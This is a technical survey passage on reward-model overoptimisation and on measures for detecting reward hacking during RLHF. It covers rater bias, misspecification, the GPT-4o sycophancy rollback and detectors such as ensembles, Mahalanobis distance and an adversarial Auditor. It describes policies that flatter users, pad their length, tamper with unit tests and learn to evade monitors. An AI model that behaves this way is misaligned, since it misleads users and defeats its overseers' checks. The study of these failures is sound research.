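The way reward models are fitted can also exaggerate their scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimisation to the network's hidden state, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the score. The score is the product of the hidden state's norm (its length), the norm of the last layer's weights, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected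 responses widens. Because the norm of the weights stays close to 1 during training, the gap widens through changes in the hidden states, whose norms spread out.

The researchers trained reward models on 51,200 pairs from UltraFeedback, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. As a remedy, they added a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each training batch. The policy's gold score stopped improving in the second half of training with the ordinary loss, but it kept rising with the penalty. A loss that widened the gaps further made reward models less accurate, which supports the explanation. But removing the norms from the loss altogether also made them less accurate, so the norms must carry useful information.

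The reason the penalty works is less clear. It doesn't directly limit extreme scores, since scores of 10 and −10 average zero and incur no penalty. Averaged over random batches, the penalty mainly discourages differences in average score between prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain. On the RM-Bench benchmark, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard comparisons from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy ones from 88.4% to 81.9%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%.

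The explanation based on large norms also overlaps with positivity. Hong and colleagues define overoptimisation as a failure to generalise to new prompts or to responses from new models. On new prompts, the ordinary reward model's rank correlation with the gold model was 0.705 when the responses came from the 17 models in the training data, and 0.587 when they came from four other models. Large norms may therefore be one way that poor support leads to high scores, rather than a separate cause of overoptimisation.

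More data might not correct the exaggeration in experiments like these. If a gold model always labels the response it scores higher as the better one, the reward model's loss keeps falling as the gaps between its scores widen, however many pairs are labelled. Human labellers disagree with one another, which limits how large the best-fitting gap can be.

### Raters who prefer the wrong thing

Suppose labellers add 0.5 to a response's reward for each unit of flattery, although each unit actually lowers the response's value by 0.5. With 16 comparisons of responses that differ by one unit of flattery, the standard error of the fitted weight on flattery is about 0.5, so there is a 16% chance that the weight is negative and the reward model correctly penalises flattery. With 1,600 comparisons, that chance is practically zero. More data improves the reward model's estimate of what labellers prefer,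 which makes it more likely to wrongly reward flattery.

Rater bias can also produce the familiar rise and fall. Suppose π_ref writes a poor answer 50% of the time, a good one 45% of the time and a flattering one 5% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, but labellers' choices imply rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reward model has learned these values exactly, from thousands of comparisons of each answer. The KL-penalised objective then gives these results:

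| β | Share of flattering answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 1/2 | 42% | 1.34 | 0.51 |
| 1/4 | 86% | 1.85 | 0.14 |

The curve has this shape because the overrated answer is uncommon under π_ref. It would look the same whether labellers had compared that answer thousands of times or once, so one cannot diagnose a shortage of data from the curve alone.

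Labels can also mislead when a harmless feature accompanies good answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tests this with Anthropic's public comparisons. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained reward models on the result. In the test set they added it to 30% of each group, so it no longer predicted which response was chosen. The standard reward model was 59.2% accurate on test pairs from the same dataset, compared with 70.6% for a model trained and tested without the phrase.

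The training data had enough support, since the phrase appeared only on the chosen response in 64% of pairs and only on the rejected one in 4%, a ratio of 16 to 1. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model would therefore add log 16, or 2.8 points, to the reward of any response with the phrase, equivalent to a 94% preference. In 42% of test pairs, exactly one response has the phrase. A model that always preferred that response, and kept its usual accuracy on the other pairs, would be about 62% accurate, so the standard model seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely.

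The paper's own reward model, which separates the features of a text into two groups and computes the reward from one of them, lost only 1.7 points. The protection must come from the design of the network, because the comparisons would look the same if people really did like the phrase, so the model can't have learned from them that it was irrelevant. The same design could also discard a feature that people do care about.

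### When the person who asks also judges

Confounding arises when people who ask different questions also want different answers. Suppose specialists make up 20% of a chatbot's users but write 90% of the technical prompts in its preference data, and that everyone judges the answers to their own prompts. Specialists choose a brief answer over a detailed one 80% of the time, and other users 30% of the time. Brief answers are then chosen for 75% of the technical prompts, and the reward model scores them 1.1 higher than detailed ones. If all users had judged those answers, only 40% would have chosen the brief one, and the reward model would have scored it 0.4 lower.

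Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would give the same 75%. That figure is right only while specialists write 90% of the technical prompts. Developers could correct it by recording who each rater was and giving more weight to the non-specialists. This works only if some non-specialists have judged technical answers, so correcting for the confounding again requires positivity, now for combinations of raters and prompts.

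Liu and colleagues point out that differences between annotators also make it unclear what a reward model should estimate. The target could be the average person's preference, a particular group's, each individual's, or a compromise that protects against the worst case. More comparisons can make any of these estimates more precise, but someone still has to choose which one to target.

Mixing different raters can also break the Bradley-Terry model, even when each rater follows it exactly. Suppose half the raters are careful and choose the better response 95% of the time when the true gap is 1, while the other half choose at random. Together they choose the better response 73% of the time at that gap. If their combined choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, they would choose it 88% of the time when the gap is 2, but they would choose it only 75% of the time.

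### When the preference model is wrong

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two kinds of misspecification. The preference model is misspecified if people's choices don't depend on the difference between two rewards in the way it assumes, for example because preferences are circular or vary with the situation. The reward model is misspecified if a true reward exists but no setting of the model's parameters can represent it. Developers can be sure of reaching the best policy with enough data only if both models are correctly specified.

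*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the Bradley-Terry model is misspecified, the reward it learns depends on μ, the distribution from which the compared responses are drawn. This holds even with infinite data and even among distributions that cover exactly the same responses.

The proof starts from a property of the best fit. For every response y in the support of μ,

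P(y beats a random response from μ) = P_BT(y beats a random response from μ)

where P is the true chance and P_BT is the chance that the fitted rewards imply. The fit therefore gets each response's average win rate right, but it may get individual match-ups wrong. Changing μ changes the opponents over which the fit takes that average. If the model is wrong about some match-up, making that opponent more common creates a mismatch in the average, and the rewards have to change to remove it.

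For example, suppose there are three equally large groups of raters. One ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Every rater is consistent, but two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If 60% of the responses in the data are copies of one answer and the other two answers make up 20% each, the fitted rewards with unlimited data are:

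| Most common response in the data | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |
| C | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |

The reward model always gives the highest reward to the response that beats the most common one. When B is most common, the model ranks A above C, although two-thirds of raters prefer C to A. Every response has a propensity of at least 20%, so a positivity failure doesn't explain this mismatch, and neither does noise.

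Fresh labels don't solve the problem either, because retraining could cycle indefinitely. If B dominates the data, a strongly optimised policy will write A. Once A dominates the new data, the best-scoring response is C. When C dominates, it is B, and then the cycle repeats.

This makes the evidence from experiments with new labels harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers and Wolf and colleagues both obtained better policies by changing the distribution of labelled responses while keeping their number the same. Better support would explain those gains, but so would a misspecified reward model that fits best where its data are densest, as in Ackermann and colleagues' toy problem. The gains are evidence against rater bias as the main cause of overoptimisation in those experiments, since the same raters would have repeated their mistakes in the new labels.

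One remedy is to stop assigning a reward to each response. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts which one people would choose, then look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the circular example, that policy writes each response a third of the time. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the preference model doesn't depend on μ, though with limited data it still can. This method needs more overlap because reward gaps no longer add up along a chain of comparisons, so somebody has to compare A with C directly, or the network has to generalise from similar pairs.

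Ye and colleagues keep the reward model but reduce the variance of its estimates by using a more flexible preference model. The terms they add to the loss cancel out on average, so the reward model still converges on the same misspecified reward. Their method makes better use of limited data but doesn't remove the error that would remain with unlimited data.

### Does staying near the data prevent reward hacking?

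Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that policies that stayed closer to the reward model's data suffered more from overoptimisation. If poor support were the main cause, they should have suffered less. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three levels of conservatism, set by β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then optimised each policy on school mathematics problems against the average score of three reward models, also trained on UltraFeedback. To measure overoptimisation, they divided the proxy reward and the true accuracy by their starting values and added up the amounts by which the first ratio exceeded the second.

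| β | Damage from reward hacking | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The average distance between the DPO policies' responses and the reward model's training data fell from about 0.175 at the lowest β to 0.163 at the highest. The most conservative policy was thus closest to the data, but it showed the most damage afterwards and the reward models disagreed most about it.

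This result would be important if it held up, but the evidence is weak. Three conditions can come in six orders, so damage would increase with β across all three by chance one time in six. The paper reports the correlation as significant at the 5% level, but three data points are too few to support that.

The measure of damage is also doubtful. For most of training, the gap between proxy and true reward was negative, meaning accuracy was ahead of the proxy relative to their starting values. The total ignores those periods. At the lowest β, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero and the researchers divided by a tiny number instead. The penalty in the second stage of training also rose with β, so the three runs differed in more than how conservatively they began.

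The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a policy's responses less varied and pushes them out of the reward model's data. But the policies' entropy, a measure of variety, was almost the same at all three levels of conservatism, and the responses' distance from the data fell as training became more conservative. The proof meant to show that entropy falls as β rises actually shows that it increases.

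The distances may mean little here because the researchers measured them from the average of a varied dataset, and a response can be close to that average without resembling anything in the data. The study is a reason to test whether closeness to the data protects a policy, but it doesn't show that closeness does harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for flattering users. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.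 It also says user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

A change in weights can have this effect even if every reward model stays the same. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the user signal adds 2. Flattery then lowers the policy's total reward by 0.7 points when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but raises it by 0.2 when they are 0.6 and 0.4.

The best evidence for rater bias comes from the tests before release, when OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and they seemed to like it. They were judging the new policy's own responses, so we wouldn't expect their approval if the policy had only exploited a gap in the ratings. The primary signal had also been restraining flattery, so at least one part of the reward seems to have scored flattering responses correctly.

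Confounding may have added to the bias, because the person who rates a ChatGPT response is normally the one who asked for it. People looking for reassurance therefore rate the reassurance they get, and nobody less involved rates the same responses.

The policy may also have gone beyond what users had rated. Lambert's lecture includes an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". Users may have rated plenty of ordinary compliments but very few responses that endorsed a delusion. A reward model that had learned to favour warmth could then have overrated warm responses that endorsed delusions, which would be a failure of latent positivity. OpenAI adds that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so older ratings may have covered such conversations poorly. Within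 two days of the full release, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, which suggests that the small test had missed some important situations.

The public record shows that users' ratings were part of the reward and that testers' approval was a poor guide to whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI hasn't said how often the rated responses flattered users, how far the new policy had moved from those responses, or how it weighted the reward signals. Without that information, outsiders can't calculate how much of the error came from well-supported responses.

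OpenAI could count the flattering responses that users had rated and check whether they received more thumbs-up than equally accurate responses without flattery. It could also ask a broad group of users to rate the update's most extreme responses. If users approved of both mild and extreme flattery, more ratings would only have strengthened the flattery. If they liked mild flattery but rejected the extreme kind, ratings of extreme responses would have helped. Early testers' approval makes rater bias the more likely explanation for everyday flattery, but the worst replies could still have come from extrapolation.

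## Whether overlap can be measured during training

Labellers can't judge every response a policy writes during training. Developers would therefore like an alarm that they can compute from the responses alone, and that goes off when the policy leaves the range where its reward model is reliable. A useful measure would have to meet five demands:

- It needs no new human labels, so developers can compute it throughout training.
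- It rises before the true reward falls.
- It follows the reward model's errors. A measure of mere novelty will also go off when a policy learns to write better answers than any in the data.
- Developers can set the alarm level in advance, without knowing how the run will turn out.
- It keeps working when the policy is trained to keep it low.

The last requirement matters because developers use monitors to decide when to stop training, or as terms in the loss. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that this puts the monitor under optimisation pressure.

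*Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a chatbot, gives an example of what developers currently monitor. During RLHF, its developers tracked the training reward, a reward model's score on a separate set of prompts, and the average length of responses. The separate prompts show whether the policy's gains extend to new questions, but a reward model that overrates a habit will probably overrate it there too. Tracking length helps catch one known exploit, in which the policy writes longer responses to raise its reward. None of the three measures how well the labelled data cover the responses the policy writes.

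### Divergence from the reference policy

The KL divergence from π_ref is the usual measure of how far a policy has moved, and developers can estimate it from the policy's samples with little compute. But overlap depends on the distribution that produced the labelled responses, so this KL measures distance from the wrong distribution when those responses came from a source other than π_ref.

The divergence also counts every change in wording, regardless of its effect on the reward. Suppose π_ref opens 5% of its answers with a compliment, and the policy learns to do so every time but changes nothing else. The divergence is then ln 20, or about 3 nats. The policy described earlier, which turned 500 even choices between synonyms into 60–40 choices, has a divergence of about 10 nats. A threshold of 5 nats would therefore flag the change in synonyms but miss the flattery. Wang and colleagues make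 the same criticism, also using sycophantic tone as the example.

No single warning threshold seems to work across runs. In Xu and colleagues' summarisation experiment, one policy at 9 nats and another at 114 had nearly the same win rate. Gao and colleagues fitted the constants in their formula for the best-of-N peak to gold scores, which a real project doesn't have.

### A model of the labelled responses

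Dai and colleagues instead measured distance from the labelled data by counting the tokens in each response to which μ̂, their model of the labelled responses, assigned a probability below 0.0001. Dividing this count by the total number of tokens gives the share of unsupported tokens and removes the direct effect of length. The measure needs no new labels and is somewhat related to error, since in the run they highlight, their proxy was 76% accurate on supported responses and 58% accurate on unsupported ones. However, the count gave little warning because it rose at about the same time as the gold reward began to fall.

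The measure did well under optimisation pressure, since BSPO kept the count low while the gold reward rose. But once training holds the count near zero, it is not much use as a warning. If the reward model overrates something the policy can express in ordinary words, the count will stay near zero while the true reward falls.

Another weakness of likelihood is that strange text can be easy to predict. If a response repeats one sentence fifty times, a language model soon gives each repeated token a probability close to 1, so the repetition adds no unsupported tokens. Similarly, Nalisnick and others found in 2018 that an image model could rate pictures from a different dataset as more likely than the kind it had learned from. Dai and colleagues cite that work when they argue that uncertainty estimates may fail on unfamiliar responses.

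### Telling policy responses from labelled ones

We can also test overlap by training a classifier to distinguish labelled responses from policy responses. We collect equal numbers of each for the same prompts, train on part of this mixture, and measure the classifier's accuracy on the rest.

D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, no classifier can identify the source of a response with accuracy above 1 − η. Let e(y) be the probability that response y came from the policy. The best possible classifier always guesses the more likely source, so it is right with probability max(e(y), 1 − e(y)). Strict overlap keeps this probability at or below 1 − η for every response, so the classifier's average accuracy can't exceed 1 − η either. A developer who wants density ratios no larger than 99 needs η = 0.01, so an accuracy above 99% would prove that strict overlap fails for that η.

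This lets developers set an alarm level in advance, but low accuracy doesn't show that overlap is good. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like μ 99% of the time and otherwise produces outputs that μ never produces. Strict overlap fails, yet the best possible classifier is right only 50.5% of the time. A weak classifier could also miss differences that a better one would find.

High accuracy, on the other hand, may reflect harmless differences of style. A classifier can recognise the policy that favours some synonyms just by counting them. The favoured words appear about 250 times in a labelled response and 300 times in one from the policy, with a standard deviation of about 11. A cutoff of 275 classifies about 99% of responses correctly, though nobody would judge the two kinds differently.

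Giving the classifier the reward model's internal features instead of the text should help with this. If the reward model represents "big" and "large" in the same way, the classifier can't use the difference between them. But it also can't use any other difference that the reward model doesn't represent, such as whether a confident answer is correct.

The classifier's probabilities also give an estimate of the density ratio π/μ, e(y)/(1 − e(y)), even when μ is unknown. Ackermann and colleagues' reweighting method needs the reference policy's probability of every labelled response, which they list as a limitation. A classifier would remove that need. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (2024) recommends a classifier over estimating the two densities separately, because the errors in the separate estimates accumulate. It also raises the estimated ratio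 to a power between 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. That paper used the ratio to train a policy, so it doesn't show how well the ratio would work as an alarm.

### Effective sample size

Density ratios can be turned into a number that is easier to interpret. Give each of n labelled responses the weight w = π/μ. Their effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² ≈ n/C

because the weights average 1 and their squares average the coverage coefficient C. If C is 500, then 30,000 labelled responses are worth only 60. An average over the policy's responses, estimated by reweighting all 30,000, is about as precise as one from 60 responses that the policy wrote itself.

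If the labelled responses came from π_ref, we can work this out for best-of-N sampling:

| N | C | What 30,000 labelled responses are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 | 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 60 |
| 60,000 | 30,000 | 1 |

The last row is the strongest selection that Gao and colleagues tried.

In principle, we could use the same weights to estimate the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses without new labels, by giving more weight to held-out comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. But each comparison contains two responses, and weighting both roughly squares C. With a C of 10, a set of 30,000 comparisons is equivalent to about 300 unweighted ones, and with a C of 500, to less than one.

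The estimated effective sample size can also be high when support is absent. Suppose a policy writes a response half the time that μ produces once in a million times, and otherwise behaves like μ. C is about 250,000, so 30,000 labelled responses have an effective sample size of about 0.1. But there is a 97% chance that the response appears nowhere in the dataset. Every observed weight is then 0.5, and the formula gives the full 30,000 because the weights are equal. Sachdeva and colleagues' check that the average weight is 1 would reveal the problem, since the average here is 0.5.

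Harmless changes in wording inflate both C and KL, so the ratios are informative only if we compute them from features that affect the reward.

### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained to do the same job. If its members disagree about a response, at least some of them must be wrong. For J models with scores r_1 to r_J and an average score of r̄, the disagreement is

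D = (1/J) Σ_j (r_j − r̄)²

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what this can detect. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part c that all the models share and an independent part u of its own. Then

variance of the error in r̄ = var(c) + var(u)/J

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J · var(u)

The shared error c doesn't appear in the second formula, and we can't recover it from the scores alone. If flattering responses were truly one point better than we thought, and every model's error on them were one point lower, all the scores would stay the same.

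If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, J models are worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were worth only about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones.

They also took five reward models in every possible combination and used each combination to choose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Compared with single models, the full set of five reduced the overstatement in the chosen answer's score by 0.107 and raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the gains could be different for a stronger one.

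Afrin and Shihab then tried to certify how much damage selection could do, using 80 labelled pairs. The certificate was valid but useless, because it needed an allowance of about 0.61 for sampling error, while the variance they were trying to bound was about 0.017. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

Older studies reached similar conclusions, and newer experiments mostly support them. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement was only weakly related to error, and that using it to choose which comparisons to label worked no better than choosing at random. In 2023, Eisenstein and others found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it, because all members shared some errors. Ensembles helped more when their members differed before reward-model training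 began. In 2025, Dai and colleagues still saw overoptimisation with ensembles of four reward models.

Using judges from different model families doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average judgement of four language models from different developers, one of them the policy itself. The reward curve was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy on school mathematics rose at first. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

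Disagreement can also conflict with other measures of support. In the three runs by Sahoo and colleagues, the policy closest to the training data caused the most disagreement. A developer watching both measures would have had no way to decide between them.

### Distance inside the reward model

Statistics offers a direct measure of uncertainty if the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the numbers in the reward model's last hidden layer. Let d_i be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and d the difference between a new response and one from π_ref. If the labellers' choices are fairly even, the standard error of the estimated difference in reward is about

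2 · √(dᵀ (Σ_i d_i d_iᵀ)⁻¹ d)

Statisticians call the quantity under the root the leverage of d. It is large when the new response differs from π_ref's response in a direction that few comparisons have measured. In the earlier example of a rarely compared stylistic habit, the response with five units of the habit has a leverage of 25/10.

Leverage measures support in the labelled comparisons, and the standard error is in units of reward, so a developer could decide in advance to distrust any score with a standard error above, say, 0.5. But the formula accounts only for noise in the fitted weights, and it assumes that the features are complete and the reward is linear in them. If the last layer represents a correct proof and a fluent but wrong one in almost the same way, both will have low leverage and the reward model will give them nearly the same score.

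*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a related measure, the Mahalanobis distance:

D(s) = √((s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m))

Here s is the reward model's compressed representation of a response, and m and S are the mean and covariance of that representation for responses from the supervised model. A small deviation from m adds a lot to D² if the supervised model's responses vary little in that direction. If the representation follows a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for how unusual each response is. The method flags responses with p-values below 0.01 and tracks their share during training.

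About 1% of the supervised model's own responses should be flagged by chance, which gives developers a baseline from the start for interpreting a much higher share. If the representation isn't normally distributed, they can instead set the cutoff at the 99th percentile for held-out responses.

Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay much further from the supervised model's responses than normal ones did. However, GPT-4 looked for common patterns of reward hacking, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds. The method also doesn't measure distance from the labelled responses. It needs a reward model trained to discard information that doesn't help to predict preferences, because the researchers did not see the same pattern in standard reward models.

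The researchers also penalised this distance during training. With Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with the penalty on 28% of helpfulness prompts and the one trained without it on 24%, with the rest tied. On harmlessness prompts the figures were 39% and 16%. The distance therefore remained useful as a penalty, but these results don't show that it would still have detected errors in responses close to the supervised model's.

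*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) examines the policy's hidden states instead. In a small case study, these differed clearly between eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones. But the hidden states for the same response also changed substantially between training steps, so a distance measured inside the policy could grow even if its responses stayed the same. A frozen reward model avoids this problem.

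### Pessimism for best-of-N

*From Curiosity to Caution*, published in April 2026, measures unfamiliarity by how hard a response is to predict. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long used prediction error as a bonus that sends an agent towards unfamiliar situations. Here it is a penalty:

1. Freeze the reward model and take T(x,y), the hidden state at one of its layers.
2. Sample responses from the language model to the training problems of GSM8K, and train a second network, P(x,y), to predict T for them.
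3. For each new candidate, calculate the unfamiliarity α = ‖P(x,y) − T(x,y)‖².
4. Return the candidate with the highest value of r̂ − λα.

P learns to predict the reward model's features for ordinary responses and should do worse on strange ones. The researchers tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 candidates per problem. P had seen only GSM8K problems, so MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) test whether the measure transfers. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

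| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. The paper describes accuracy there as rising with N throughout, but the table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak. On BigBench-Hard, selecting with the reward model alone gave very poor results, and the penalty only partly improved them.

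The design of the measure affected the results considerably. When P had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger P, with about half the prediction error, did slightly worse than a small one, apparently because it could predict unfamiliar responses too. The penalty's weight mattered less. Accuracy at N = 512 was 76.0% with a weight of 0.4, 80.2% with 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8.

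The middle column makes these results hard to interpret as evidence about reward error. Choosing the most familiar answer, without using the reward model's score, beat the reward model on all three benchmarks and beat the combination on two. Familiarity must therefore have been a good guide to correctness by itself. That is plausible in mathematics, where a model's typical answer is often its best, but it seems less likely for requests where the best response is unusual.

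Part of the gain may also come from format. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model's top-ranked answer among 1,000 candidates was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. If the benchmark's checker relies on the required format, a measure that favours well-formatted answers would improve accuracy even if it were no better at detecting reasoning errors.

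The method also uses the language model's own samples as a proxy for the reward model's training data, so it measures distance from π_ref, as KL does, but in more relevant features. Selecting among 512 candidates is also a fairly mild test, because a policy trained for thousands of steps against r̂ − λα could learn to write bad responses that P predicts well.

### Detectors trained on examples of exploitation

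The measures described so far flag unusual responses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train a detector on examples of exploitation. They train two networks against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a language model that learns to get high scores without being caught. The Auditor is a classifier that takes the reward model's last hidden layer as input and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good.

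The Auditor's good examples are preferred responses from the comparison data, checked against a measure of success for each task. Its bad examples are Hacker responses that score well above the preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unexpected direction. The expected direction is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. The two networks then keep learning from each other, and the Auditor also trains on a store of earlier exploits so that it doesn't forget them.

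The experiments covered three kinds of exploitation: sycophancy, excessive length, and tampering with unit tests in programming tasks. The Auditor's average AUC was 0.82, meaning that it ranked a random good response above a random exploit 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a set of 1,000 responses with similarly high scores, half of which were exploits, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. The reward model's hidden layer therefore contained information about exploitation that its final score did not reflect.

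Beigi and colleagues also report much better error rates, with the Auditor wrongly flagging 4% to 7% of good responses and missing 5% to 9% of exploits. Those rates imply an average AUC of at least 0.87, so they must come from an easier set of responses than the AUC of 0.82 did.

To use the Auditor in training, the researchers multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's probability, so that suspected exploits earned almost nothing. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

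| | Before RLHF | PPO | PPO with retrained reward model | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Response length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Test tampering | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Helpfulness in the sycophancy test was almost the same with the Auditor as under ordinary PPO. The third column shows results from retraining the reward model once on the Hacker's responses, so the Auditor's advantage doesn't come only from extra data. Although it missed a good deal of test tampering, this is the best evidence so far that a detector can keep working under optimisation, because the Auditor stayed fixed while PPO trained against the reward it controlled.

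The detector is weak against kinds of exploit it hasn't seen. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or excessive length detected the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer between either of these and test tampering gave an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues add that their method may miss failures that follow the usual direction of preference or that come from flaws in the preference data.

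Early detection is difficult even for a good detector, because exploits are rare at first. For sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues report a detector that misses 8.6% of exploits and wrongly flags 6.8% of good responses. If 1% of a policy's responses were exploits, only about 12% of the responses flagged at those error rates would be real exploits. The share of responses flagged would rise from 6.8% with no exploits to 7.6%. A developer could detect that rise by running the detector on about 8,000 unlabelled responses, but only if the rate of false alarms stays constant as the policy's style changes.

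Another option is to give a language model the whole transcript and ask whether it contains reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests this on examples from eleven public datasets. On open-ended tasks, the AUC ranged from 0.817 to 0.962 across models, but even the four strongest models did worse on long transcripts involving tools. Extra training improved some results, but much as with the Auditor, the improvement did not transfer to other kinds of task.

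Wang and colleagues describe evaluator stress testing, which changes a response's formatting or damages its content and measures how much each change affects the score. If the formatting changes affect it more, the reward model is probably rewarding the wrong thing. The test doesn't depend on support, so it could also find errors where labels are plentiful, but it can only find errors involving features that someone thinks to vary.

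### How the measures compare

| Measure | What it compares the policy with | Alarm level set in advance? | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | π_ref | No level that carries over between runs | Uses the wrong distribution and counts harmless wording |
| Share of unsupported tokens | Labelled responses | For each token, but not for a whole run | Treats strange but predictable text as supported |
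| Classifier accuracy | Labelled responses | Yes, 1 − η | Detects harmless style and misses rare bad responses |
| Effective sample size | Labelled responses | Yes, from the precision required | Looks good when a response is absent from the data |
| Ensemble disagreement | Other reward models | No | Misses errors that all members share |
| Leverage | Labelled comparisons | Yes, in units of reward | Misses features that the last layer lacks |
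| Mahalanobis distance | Supervised model's responses | Yes, from the false-alarm rate | Has worked only in a specially trained reward model |
| Prediction error | π_ref's responses | No, it needs tuning | Favours typical answers, whatever their quality |
| Auditor | Known exploits | Partly, from its error rates | Misses new kinds of exploit |

No measure in the table meets all five requirements. None has been shown to warn reliably before the true reward falls, and those with a clear alarm threshold mostly detect novelty. The Auditor comes closest to tracking reward error, but it needed examples of good and bad responses.

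Developers could also monitor results directly instead of measuring support. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes ending a run when its scores on downstream evaluations deteriorate. The method wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs, but this result comes only from a simulator with curves modelled on Gao and colleagues' findings. Evaluations with an answer key need no new labels, but they detect a decline only after it has begun, and many of the qualities that reward models are supposed to capture have no answer key.

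### Using a few labels to calibrate a support score

A small number of new labels can show whether a support score follows reward error in a particular run. Suppose a developer has 30,000 labelled comparisons, a reward model that is 75% accurate on held-out pairs, and a policy that has trained for 400 steps. The procedure could go as follows:

1. Calculate the leverage of some held-out labelled responses in the reward model's last layer, and find the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th percentile. These values divide responses into four bands.
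2. Sample several responses from the policy to each of a few thousand prompts, and assign every response to a band.
3. Form pairs of responses to the same prompt that fall in the same band, and choose 200 pairs at random from each band.
4. Ask people to choose the better response in each pair, without showing them the scores.
5. Calculate how often the reward model agrees with them, and plot this accuracy against support.

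All the responses come from the same training step, so timing can't explain a difference between bands, unlike in Dai and colleagues' experiment. The developer should still check that response lengths and the score gaps within pairs are similar across bands, because pairs with close scores are harder to judge.

Suppose the results are these:

| Leverage, compared with labelled responses | Share of policy's responses, step 100 | Share, step 400 | Accuracy on 200 pairs | Standard error |
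|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 40% | 15% | 74% | 3.1 points |
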